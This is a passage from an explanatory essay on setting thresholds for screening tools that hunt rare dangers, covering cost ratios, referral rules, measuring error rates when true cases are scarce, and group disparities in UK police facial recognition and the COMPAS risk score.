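|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief stop | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search | 50% | 16.6 points |
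| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending parental rights | 73% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% | 7.0 points |

By the cost formula, a 90% standard means that convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A 42% standard means that a needless stop is slightly less bad than failing to stop someone who deserved it. The judges disagreed most about the standards for police action in the street. A judge one standard deviation below the average would allow a stop at about 20%, while a judge one standard deviation above it would require about 65%.

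### Passing the case to a reviewer

An operator who is unsure can also refer the case to someone else. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when this is worthwhile. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of his rule, in which the system should refer a case when the expected loss from deciding it is at least the cost of referring it.

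*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for two classes and equally costly errors. If a referral costs a fraction c of an error, the system flags people whose probability of danger is above 1 − c, passes those below c and refers the rest. If c is 0.2, for example, it flags people above 80%, passes those below 20% and refers those in between. If c is more than one half, it should never refer anyone, because guessing has a lower expected cost.

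*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends the rule to unequal costs, provided that a referral costs less than an error and more than a correct decision. If a referral costs R, its expected cost is lower than that of passing the person when q is above R/C_miss, and lower than that of acting at once when q is below 1 − R/C_FA.

Suppose that in the invented population a needless police visit costs 1, a miss costs 10,000, and a review costs 0.01 and is always right. The system should take no action on anyone with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, and should send the police without review only when that chance is above 99%. Practically nobody scores that high, so all of the roughly 232,000 flags go to reviewers. The total cost falls from about 35,000 to about 3,500.

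Few organisations could review that many people, and no reviewer is always right. If a team has time to review 1,000 people, it should choose those with the highest scores. That puts the threshold at about 3.09, and the group includes fewer than half of the dangerous people. The lowest-scoring person in the group has about a 1 in 840 chance of being dangerous. Reviewing one more person like that would cost 0.01 units and save about 12, so if the operator believes these figures, it should hire more reviewers. Until then, the threshold depends on the staff budget rather than on the costs of the errors.

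*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method that caps how often the classifier may refer cases, so the operator need not state exact costs. It also notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real system has. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, which concerns American defence and homeland security programmes, recommends arranging detectors in tiers. Even detectors that raise many false alarms can then perform better together than any one alone, if the later tiers add independent evidence.

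### Checking a range of cost ratios

An operator who cannot settle on one cost ratio can still ask whether a tool is useful for every ratio that seems reasonable. Medical researchers do this with decision-curve analysis. They take a threshold probability t, the chance of disease at which a doctor would just be willing to treat, and calculate the tool's net benefit. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives the formula, which in terms of hit rate H and false-alarm rate F is

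net benefit = b × H − (1 − b) × F × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) equals C_FA/C_miss. The formula therefore takes the hits per person screened and subtracts the false alarms per person screened, counting each false alarm as t/(1 − t) hits. Analysts plot the resulting net benefit for many values of t and compare it with the net benefit of flagging everybody and with zero, the net benefit of flagging nobody. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), a tool is useful only at thresholds where its net benefit is higher than both.

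For the invented population and a cost ratio of 10,000, the classifier's net benefit is 6.5 per million people, which is as good as catching 6.5 of the ten dangerous people with no false alarms. Flagging everybody has a net benefit of −90 per million.

Real tools do less well in this comparison. Fazel and colleagues built a risk calculator for violent reoffending within two years among Swedish prisoners. At its tested cut-off, it does better than flagging everyone or flagging no one only when t is between about 11% and 37%. Someone who thinks a miss is more than eight times as bad as a false alarm would do better to flag every prisoner, and someone who thinks it is less than 1.7 times as bad would do better to flag none. Either of them could get better results from the calculator by changing its cut-off.

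The Brier score, a common measure of how accurate stated probabilities are, can hide this because it averages over all possible cost ratios. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* suggests averaging only over the thresholds that matter for the decision, such as those from 5% to 20%.

### Asking people for the ratio

Scurich and colleagues call the acceptable trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment". They applied the formula to the US Transportation Security Administration, which picks out low-risk airline passengers for quicker screening, and argued that the agency makes this judgment implicitly in its current process. But they did not ask anyone what the ratio should be. In their main calculations, they assumed that both errors are equally bad and that half the passengers are low-risk.

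They also learned that the agency does not use a sharp threshold. A better score raises a passenger's chance of quicker screening but does not guarantee it, so that an attacker can't rely on getting through. With a d′ of 3, a moderate amount of this randomness nearly doubled the expected cost of errors, from 0.07 to 0.13 per passenger. The calculation does not include the attacks that the randomness might deter.

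Scurich and John studied when hospitals should strap down psychiatric patients, and obtained 22 usable questionnaires from psychiatrists and former patients. Each person first said which error was worse, restraining someone who would not have been violent or failing to restrain someone who would have been. They then said how many of the less serious errors they would accept to avoid one of the more serious ones.

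The median doctor would accept seven needless restraints to prevent one miss. By the formula, that justifies restraint when the chance of violence exceeds 12.5%, although Scurich and John put the threshold at about 15%. The median former patient would accept 141 misses to prevent one needless restraint, which justifies restraint only when the chance exceeds 99%. One doctor would accept any number of needless restraints to prevent one miss, which would mean restraining everyone.

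Twenty-two people recruited through the researchers' contacts cannot represent doctors or patients in general, but the difference between the two medians has a large practical effect. Suppose one patient in ten will be violent and clinicians predict violence with a d′ of 1, near the top of the range Scurich and John cite. The hospital would restrain almost no one if it used the former patients' ratio, but about a quarter of all patients if it used the doctors' ratio, and more than three quarters of those restrained would not have been violent.

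Scurich and John then combined the two groups' ratios into one. Weighting the groups equally gives a threshold of 82%, but giving the doctors' view nine times as much weight lowers it to 22%. Combining the ratios replaces the disagreement about restraints with one about how much each group's opinion should count, and the formula cannot resolve either disagreement.

### Objections to putting a price on errors

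The doctors and patients probably disagreed partly because patients suffer the needless restraints, while staff are often the ones a violent patient would attack. A single total of the harms doesn't show who suffers them. The American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015) describes a survey by Scurich of more than 500 American adults. Most said that convicting an innocent person was worse than acquitting a guilty one, but more than a quarter of participants effectively reversed their preference when asked which error they would rather suffer themselves.

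The participants also varied considerably in how much worse they thought one error was than the other. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold is 91%, close to the judges' average for a criminal conviction. Judges may agree on that figure because they share a tradition, which doesn't exist for cameras or chat classifiers.

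A more fundamental objection is that some harms should not be traded off against others. If a harmless person has a right not to be handcuffed on a weak suspicion, then the harm a stranger might do cannot simply be weighed against that right. The formula does not account for such a right. If C_miss is high enough, the formula would justify sending armed officers to someone with a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous.

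American law seems not to follow this reasoning. According to *Lay judgements of the probable cause standard* (2018), case law requires courts to apply the same standard of probable cause whatever the crime or the type of search. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes an earlier survey in which Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked judges how sure they would need to be to convict someone of each of 14 crimes, from forgery to murder. The answers differed only slightly, although a murderer who goes free is usually more dangerous than a forger. The judges may have regarded the standard as a right that does not depend on the stakes. Their answers are also consistent with the formula, because a wrongly convicted person is punished more severely for murder than for forgery, so both costs rise and the ratio between them may stay much the same.

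An operator can respect such a right by setting a minimum probability for each action and weighing costs only above that minimum. If the minimum for a stop were the judges' 42%, a person in the invented population would need a score of at least about 5.2 to be stopped. Only about 1% of dangerous people score that high, so the score alone could almost never justify a stop. An analyst could still use the scores to decide whose case to look at first.

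Defenders of the formula reply that every threshold implies a cost ratio, even if no one states it. Lungo and Johnson note that vendors or agencies often set thresholds without public debate. In the philosophy of science, *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) proposes using signal detection theory to work out how far social and moral values should change the evidence a scientist requires.

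The implied ratio of C_miss to C_FA is (1 − b)/b divided by the likelihood ratio at the threshold. In the invented population, a threshold of 1.5 implies that a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 4 implies about 55 times. An operator who chose 1.5 because it lies halfway between the two groups would have to justify the 100,000-to-1 ratio or move the threshold.

But the implied ratio may not reflect anybody's values. If the population contained 100 dangerous people instead of ten, the same threshold of 1.5 would imply a ratio of 10,000, so an operator who doesn't know the base rate can't know what trade-off they are making. Officials may also change a threshold after a scandal without estimating any costs.

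A single threshold can imply very different cost ratios in different places, as the London cameras show. With the same threshold and equally large crowds, the Metropolitan Police got 25 alerts in Brixton but only one near Leicester Square. One alert is a rough guide to a base rate, but if people on the watchlist really were 25 times rarer near Leicester Square, the threshold implied that missing a wanted person there was 25 times worse, relative to a false alarm, than in Brixton. The force probably did not believe this, and more likely chose one threshold for every street without calculating the ratio.

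## Measuring error rates when true cases are few and misses go unseen

The calculations so far have treated the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate as known. In practice, an operator has to estimate all three, and when dangerous people are rare, estimating them takes far more data than most tests contain.

### When a test finds no false alarms

Suppose a company runs its classifier on 10,000 harmless conversations and gets no flags. The false-alarm rate is probably low, but it may not be zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n harmless cases all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. When an event never occurs in n cases, the 95% confidence interval for its rate therefore runs from 0 to about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

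If a classifier raises no false alarms in 10,000 harmless conversations, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is 3 divided by 10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, it would produce 300 false flags and at most ten true ones in the invented population, so a classifier with a perfect test record could still have a precision of only 3%. Showing that the rate is below one per million takes about three million harmless cases without a false alarm, or 4.7 million with one. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

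A count of zero errors also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers searched for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Similarly, a police force can't measure its false-alarm rate just by noting that it has received no complaints.

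The rarity of true cases does help operators put an upper limit on the false-alarm rate before they investigate anyone. Almost everyone screened is harmless, so the false-alarm rate can hardly exceed the share of people flagged. If a system flags 34 people in a million, its false-alarm rate is at most about 34 per million.

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test of the Corsight software, 401 volunteers made 3,988 passes in front of the cameras, with no false alerts at a threshold of 63. If the passes had been independent, the upper limit on the false alert rate would be about 1 in 1,300. But each volunteer made about ten passes, and some faces resemble someone on the list every time. At a threshold of 55, three people caused all seven false alerts. The laboratory's standard error for that rate is twice what independent passes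 would give, so the 3,988 passes gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. This raises the upper limit at a threshold of 63 to about 1 in 330.

These limits apply to a watchlist of 180,000 images, which the laboratory used because a long list produces more errors to study. The laboratory assumes that a list one tenth as long produces one tenth of the false alerts, which would make the limit 1 in 3,300 for 18,000 images. Its report, however, gives "< 1 in 20,000" for that list and threshold. This is a sensible best guess, given the two false alerts at a threshold of 60, but the count of zero false alerts cannot establish it.

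### Ten true cases

The hit rate is harder to measure. Suppose the operator in the invented example somehow learns who all ten dangerous people are and finds that the classifier flagged nine of them. The observed hit rate is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 99.7%. With a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, d′ could be from 1.6 to 4.3, so the classifier might be no better than a poor polygraph or might outperform London's face matcher. Even if the classifier had flagged all ten, the interval's lower limit would be 69%.

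Estimating a hit rate near 93% to within five percentage points takes about 100 true cases. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the operator would have to screen ten million people and then identify every dangerous person among them, including those the classifier missed.

### Misses that nobody looks for

Investigators usually check only the people a system flags, so they find its false alarms but few of its misses. Medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias". Cronin and Vickers illustrate it in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008) with a hypothetical cancer screening programme for 500 people, in which doctors biopsy most patients with abnormal scans but few with normal ones.

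| Scan | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent hit rate of 91%. But doctors biopsied only one in ten of the patients with normal scans, so the five cancers they found there represent about 50 among all patients with normal scans. The corrected hit rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%. The false-alarm rate falls from an apparent 42% to 9%.

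The correction is simple, but it depends heavily on a few cases. If there had been two cancers among the 40 normal scans instead of five, the corrected hit rate would be 77%, and it would be 87% with one and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which doctors checked 10%. The true area under the ROC curve was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, about as wide a range as a fully checked study of 100 people would give.

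Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

Police records also leave out missed cases. Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police scanned 144,366 people in six deployments in 2022 and made eight arrests. These figures do not show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised, although critics cited the difference between the two numbers as evidence that the method was flawed.

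The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the face-matching software for Britain's Police National Database gives a hit rate above 99% when the right person's photograph is in the database. In real investigations the police often don't know whether it is, so a search that finds nobody may be a miss or a correct result.

### Seeded tests, audits and follow-up

Testers can get round this by planting known cases. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how the National Physical Laboratory recruited volunteers from film-extras agencies and the police cadets, then sent them into the crowds at five police deployments. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every pass, so they knew when the software should have recognised that person. The volunteers were not on the live watchlist, because alerts about them would have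 interrupted the police operation. The laboratory replayed the recordings later. In the 2026 test, it ran the recordings once with the volunteers' photographs on the list to count hits, and once without them to count false alarms.

About 132,000 people other than the volunteers walked past the cameras during those deployments. The laboratory discarded all alerts about them because it did not know who they were. Mansfield also found four volunteers who seemed to be in the police photographs already, and removed those photographs so that correct matches would not count as false alarms.

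The test included nearly 4,000 passes, so the software's 89% hit rate at a threshold of 55 is accurate to within about two percentage points, but only for cooperative people. The testers told volunteers to walk through the cameras' field of view and not to look down at their phones, and the photographs on the list were taken the same day. Wanted people may avoid the cameras, and the police may have only an old picture of them, so the hit rate on the street is probably lower.

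Seeding a test with known cases works less well when the system predicts harm. A tester can write threatening messages to see whether a chat classifier flags them, but can't supply a test case of a person who is certain to commit an attack next year.

An operator can instead audit people whom the system did not flag. A random audit will seldom find a rare target. In the invented population, a threshold of 4 misses about 8.4 of the ten dangerous people, and a random audit of 1,300 unflagged people would have about a 1% chance of finding even one of those missed. Investigating everyone with a score between 3 and 4, also about 1,300 people, would find 3.4 of them on average.

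Auditing only near the threshold would overlook dangerous people to whom the classifier gives very low scores. The operator therefore also needs a random sample of everyone else, and has to weight each result by the inverse of the sampling rate. If it checks one low-scoring person in 1,000 and finds one who is dangerous, that person counts as 1,000 misses in the estimate, so a single case can change the estimate greatly, as in Cronin and Vickers's example.

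A third method is to wait and see who does harm. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the definitive X-ray test, and for the other 74 the researchers relied on the absence of clot signs during follow-up. If the check on unflagged cases is weaker than the check on flagged ones, both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate look better than they are. The same can happen with violence when police watch flagged people closely and record more of their offences, while similar offences by unflagged people go unnoticed. A fair follow-up uses the same records and the same period for everyone.

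### What stands in for danger

All these methods need a label, which is a record of whether each person was dangerous. Arrest is a common substitute, but arrests depend partly on where the police were and what they chose to pursue, which can also distort comparisons between groups. Using "arrested" as the label also gives every offence the same weight. Computer Weekly's list of offences behind the eight arrests includes both assaulting an emergency worker and an unspecified traffic offence.

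A reviewer's opinion is another stand-in, and even a few mistakes by the reviewer can greatly distort measured error rates when the target is rare. Suppose a reviewer reads everyone's file in the invented population, recognises all ten dangerous people, and labels one harmless person in 1,000 as dangerous. The reviewer is right 99.9% of the time, yet about 1,000 of the 1,010 people labelled dangerous are harmless. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the scores, the classifier's measured hit rate at a threshold of 1.5 will be about 7.5% instead of 93%.

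The measured hit rate can also be too high. If a reviewer and a classifier both mistake dark humour for a threat, the false alarm counts as a hit. Reviewers who can see the score before they decide are especially likely to agree with it.

Successful interventions distort the label too. At a threshold of 1.5, the classifier flags 9.3 of the ten dangerous people on average and misses 0.7. If a police visit prevents the harm half the time, later records will show about 4.7 flagged people who did harm and 0.7 unflagged ones, an apparent hit rate of 87%. If visits work nine times in ten, the apparent hit rate falls to 58%, and if they always work, it is zero. Each person stopped by a visit also looks like a false alarm, and a classifier retrained on these records will learn to give such people lower scores.

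If a flagged person gets a visit and does no harm, the flag may have been wrong or the visit may have prevented the harm. To tell which, an operator can run the classifier for a time without acting on it, or choose at random which flagged people get a visit. Both are hard to defend if the flag might be right and the harm is serious. A less troubling option is to compare people just above the threshold, who get a visit, with people just below it, who don't. The two groups should otherwise be about equally dangerous, but dangerous people are so rare that the comparison would need an enormous population.

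### Models trained on balanced data

Because true cases are scarce, developers often train a classifier on a dataset in which half the examples are dangerous people. A model trained on the invented population without this balancing could learn to label everyone harmless. Balanced data avoids this, but the model's probabilities are then correct only for a population in which half the people are dangerous.

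The correction follows from Bayes' theorem:

corrected odds = model's odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds).

With balanced training data, the prior odds of danger are 1 to 1. If the model gives a person a 99% chance of being dangerous, the odds are 99 to 1. In the invented population, the prior odds are 1 to 99,999, so the corrected odds are 99 to 99,999, or a chance of about 0.1%.

| Probability from the balanced model | Corrected, base rate 1% | Corrected, base rate 0.001% |
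|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.009% |
| 99% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 1.0% |

In the invented example, a balanced model gives a probability of 50% at a score of 1.5. An operator who keeps 50% as the cut-off will therefore flag 67,000 harmless people without deciding to.

The formula assumes that only the proportion of dangerous people differs between the training data and the field. Within each group, dangerous or harmless, the people in the training data must resemble those in the field. This assumption often fails for the harmless group. If developers train a chat classifier on explicit threats and ordinary small talk, the training data may contain no crime fiction or song lyrics, and adjusting the odds won't fix the resulting errors.

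Testing on balanced data also makes precision look too high, as attack-heavy datasets do for intrusion detectors. *Temporal and Behaviour-Aware Multimodal Modelling for Hour-Ahead Hypoglycaemia Prediction During Ramadan Fasting* describes models that warn people with diabetes of low blood sugar, which occurred in about 4% of cases. When the researchers tested the same models on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, measures based on precision rose markedly while the hit rate stayed stable.

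### Choosing a summary number

At a threshold of 1.5, the hypothetical classifier is 93% accurate and the area under its ROC curve is 0.98, yet only one flag in 7,200 is correct. The ROC area is high because a dangerous person nearly always scores higher than a harmless person picked at random. But there are 99,999 harmless people for each dangerous one, and several thousand of them score above 1.5.

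Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC curves can mislead readers when true cases are few. They compared two sets of 20 cases, both with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Precision was 60% in the set with ten true cases and 33% in the set with five, but both sets fall on the same point of the ROC plot. Saito and Rehmsmeier recommended the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the hit rate (called recall in machine learning). *ESR Essentials*, European guidance on AI in medical imaging, still recommends the area under that curve for rare conditions.

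Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) disagree in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. A classifier does not get worse when true cases become rarer, so they see no reason for a measure of its skill to change. The precision-recall area does change, which makes it useless for comparing results from datasets with different base rates. For the invented classifier, the precision-recall area is about 0.04 in the real population and about 0.98 on a balanced test, while the ROC area is 0.98 in both.

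In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that correcting a ranking mistake affects the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve differently. When a harmless person ranks just above a dangerous one, swapping them raises the ROC area by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more if they are near the top. The choice of measure should therefore depend on which mistakes matter in use, not on rarity alone. McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when misses do serious harm, and the precision-recall area when false alarms do serious harm, only the top cases get attention, and fairness between groups is not a concern. They found 424 papers asserting that the precision-recall area is better for rare targets, 167 of which cited no source.

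A police team that can investigate only the 50 highest scores cares most about the top of the ranking. But *Resolving power* (2023) warns that precision-recall curves are imprecise when samples are small and true cases rare, and a curve based on ten true cases would be very rough. Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the ROC area only where the false-alarm rate is low, for example below 10%. In the invented population, that range still includes thresholds that flag 100,000 harmless people, so the limit would have to be far lower.

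In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures. They recommend reporting the ROC area together with a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition, and a measure of practical value such as net benefit. The ROC area is not enough on its own because dividing every probability from a model by 100 would leave it unchanged, even if nobody then scored high enough for treatment.

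They rate the F1 score, a widely used average of precision and hit rate, worst of all. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* gives an example with several cancer tests. When a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, net benefit ranks the most sensitive test first and F1 ranks it last.

Someone deciding whether to believe a flag needs the hit rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold the operator uses, and the base rate among the people actually screened. The dispute over the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve matters little for this decision, because both average over thresholds that the operator does not use.

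### What a published figure needs

An operator has to publish at least five things for readers to work these out. The right-hand column gives examples for the invented classifier at a threshold of 4.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000,000 |
| Flags | 34 |
| Confirmed flags | 2 |
| How the operator confirmed them | Conviction for serious violence within two years, using the same records for everyone |
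| Estimate of misses | 3 found among all 1,300 people scoring between 3 and 4; none in a random sample of 10,000 people scoring below 3 |

The first three items give a precision of about 6% and a false-alarm rate of about 32 per million. The fourth defines "dangerous" as used here and makes clear that the count excludes harm the police prevented.

Operators leave out the last item most often, and without it nobody can calculate the hit rate or the base rate. Even with it, the uncertainty is large. By the rule of three, finding no dangerous people in the sample of 10,000 is consistent with up to 300 dangerous people among those scoring below 3. The hit rate could therefore be anywhere from below 1% (two of 305) to 40% (two of five).

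## What one threshold does to different groups

An error rate for a whole population is an average, and it can hide a group whose harmless members set off far more alarms than everyone else. Suppose a tenth of the invented population belongs to a group whose harmless members score slightly higher, with a mean of 0.5 instead of 0. They are no more dangerous than other people. Perhaps they use slang that the classifier's developers rarely came across. The two sets of harmless scores overlap by about 80%, but the false-alarm rates can be far apart:

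| Threshold | False-alarm rate, most people | False-alarm rate, higher-scoring group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.023% | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.0003% | 12 |

At a threshold of 4, this tenth of the population receives about 23 of the 52 false flags. The ratio between the two groups' false flag rates grows with the threshold because a normal curve thins out faster further from its mean. Of the people who score above 1, 42% also score above 1.5, but of those who score above 3.5, only 14% also score above 4. For a threshold t and a shift s in the group's mean, the ratio is somewhat more than e^(ts − s²/2), which is 6.5 for a threshold of 4 and a shift of 0.5.

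The absolute gap between the groups shrinks as the threshold rises. Per million people, the higher-scoring group has about 92,000 more false alarms than the other group at a threshold of 1.5, 200 more at 4 and three more at 5. A stricter threshold falsely flags fewer people in every group, but a larger share of them come from the higher-scoring group. Anyone searching for rare dangers needs a strict threshold to get usable precision, and at strict thresholds the ratio between the groups' false-alarm rates is large.

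Real ratios can be much larger than seven. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face-matching software, cites research in which the best-performing system of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women older than 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Those two groups look like opposite extremes, so the figure exaggerates the typical gap. At a threshold of 4, a shift of only 1.7 standard deviations would produce a ratio that large.

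### The software behind the Police National Database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. According to the Home Office, police search it about 25,000 times a month, usually with a still from a security camera or a phone, and the software returns the faces it scores as most similar.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan. The testers used photographs of the 401 volunteers from the London and Cardiff street trials and about 180,000 police custody images, about 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women, and Asian, Black and white men. In 3,914 searches, the volunteer's own picture was not in the database, so any face the software returned above the threshold was a false match. The table gives the share of those searches that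 produced at least one false match. The last row gives the hit rate in 3,513 other searches, where the volunteer's picture was in the database.

| Person in the submitted picture | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
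| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hit rate, everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

The groups are based on volunteers' self-reported ethnicity; the laboratory did not measure skin colour. The false-match rate also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. This is the ratio in the 0.80 column, and it is imprecise because the standard error for white women is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if only one volunteer had a false match. The rate for Black women is more precise, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 15%.

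The other columns show that the gap is not due to chance. The ratio between the rates for Black and white women is about 5 at a threshold of 0.70, 12 at 0.75 and 100 at 0.80, while the difference falls from 57 percentage points at 0.70 to 10 at 0.80. A fairly constant shift accounts for both changes. On the normal curve, the two groups' rates are 1.6 standard deviations apart at the first two thresholds and 1.8 at the third.

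The Home Office describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey write that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to say what threshold police use. But the Home Office's hit rate of over 99% is for the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, that hit rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where at least one in ten searches for a Black woman produced a false match. Inspectors still found in November 2026 that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

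A false match can make a suspect of a stranger in the database. That stranger is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the submitted picture, so who the police search for also affects who comes under suspicion. The laboratory calculated this effect at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match national arrest figures, their share fell to 9%.

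The laboratory concludes that the mix of pictures can matter more for fairness than bias in the algorithm. That is true of the totals, but Black women made up only about 1% of those arrests, and their share of the false candidates was still about nine times as large. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false candidates.

### Eight of ten false alerts

London's street cameras use different software, from the company NEC. Eight of the ten people it falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, the BBC reported. The Metropolitan Police replied that the figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

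Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people. Even with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the Black share of false alerts runs from about 44% to 97%, assuming the alerts were independent. In the 2021 census, 13.5% of Londoners were Black. If false alerts fell on Londoners at random, the chance of eight or more out of ten going to Black people would be about four in a million. That comparison is unfair to the Metropolitan Police, because they send the cameras to areas with more crime, where the crowds may differ from the city as a whole. But even in Lewisham, the borough with the largest share of Black residents, at 27%, the chance would be only about 1 in 1,400. The force's claim holds if nearly half of the passers-by were Black, or if it compared the eight with something else, such as the people on its watchlist.

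The watchlist could explain part of the imbalance. False matches are mostly between people of the same sex and ethnicity, so a list with many Black people gives a Black passer-by more chances of a false match, even if the software is equally accurate for every face. Ten alerts are far too few to separate that cause from a fault in the software. With 80 out of 100 false alerts, the interval would narrow to between about 71% and 87%, but at the 2026 rate, collecting 100 would take nearly five years.

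Laboratory tests have not settled the question either. ID Tech Wire reports that in the National Physical Laboratory's earlier test of NEC's software, Black people received significantly more false matches at thresholds of 0.58 and below. There were no false matches at 0.64, and ID Tech Wire concludes that this setting completely eliminates the possibility of bias. The test can't support that conclusion, because a test with no errors can't show how errors would divide between groups. If one group's scores were shifted relative to another's, the ratio between their false match rates would be larger at a strict threshold. The ten false alerts also probably arose at 0.64, since the High Court's account gives that threshold from July 2024, although POST gives 0.6 for the period.

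The same caution applies to the National Physical Laboratory's finding that Corsight's software showed no significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63. Three people caused all the false alerts at 55, and there were none at 63. With so few people falsely flagged, only a very large difference between groups could have reached significance.

### When the base rates differ

False-alarm rates can also differ between groups when a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. This became clear in a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years, counting a medium or high score as a flag.

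| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of recorded reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Hit rate | 72% | 52% |
| False-alarm rate | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| d′ | 0.7 | 0.8 |

ProPublica objected that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that a flag was about equally likely to be right for either group, and the numbers supported both claims.

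Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why the two complaints are hard to satisfy together. With b for the base rate, H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and P for precision, Bayes' theorem can be rearranged as

F = H × b/(1 − b) × (1 − P)/P.

If two groups have the same hit rate and the same precision but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ. With Broward County's base rates, the false-alarm rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

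This can happen even when the score has no fault. Suppose a score has only two values, high and low. In both groups, 50% of people with a high score are dangerous, and 10% of people with a low score are. The score is therefore perfectly calibrated. The operator flags everyone with a high score.

| | 1,000 people, base rate 30% | 1,000 people, base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 500, of whom 250 are dangerous | 250, of whom 125 are dangerous |
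| Low score | 500, of whom 50 are dangerous | 750, of whom 75 are dangerous |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Hit rate | 83% | 63% |
| False-alarm rate | 36% | 16% |

A harmless person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged because more people in that group score high.

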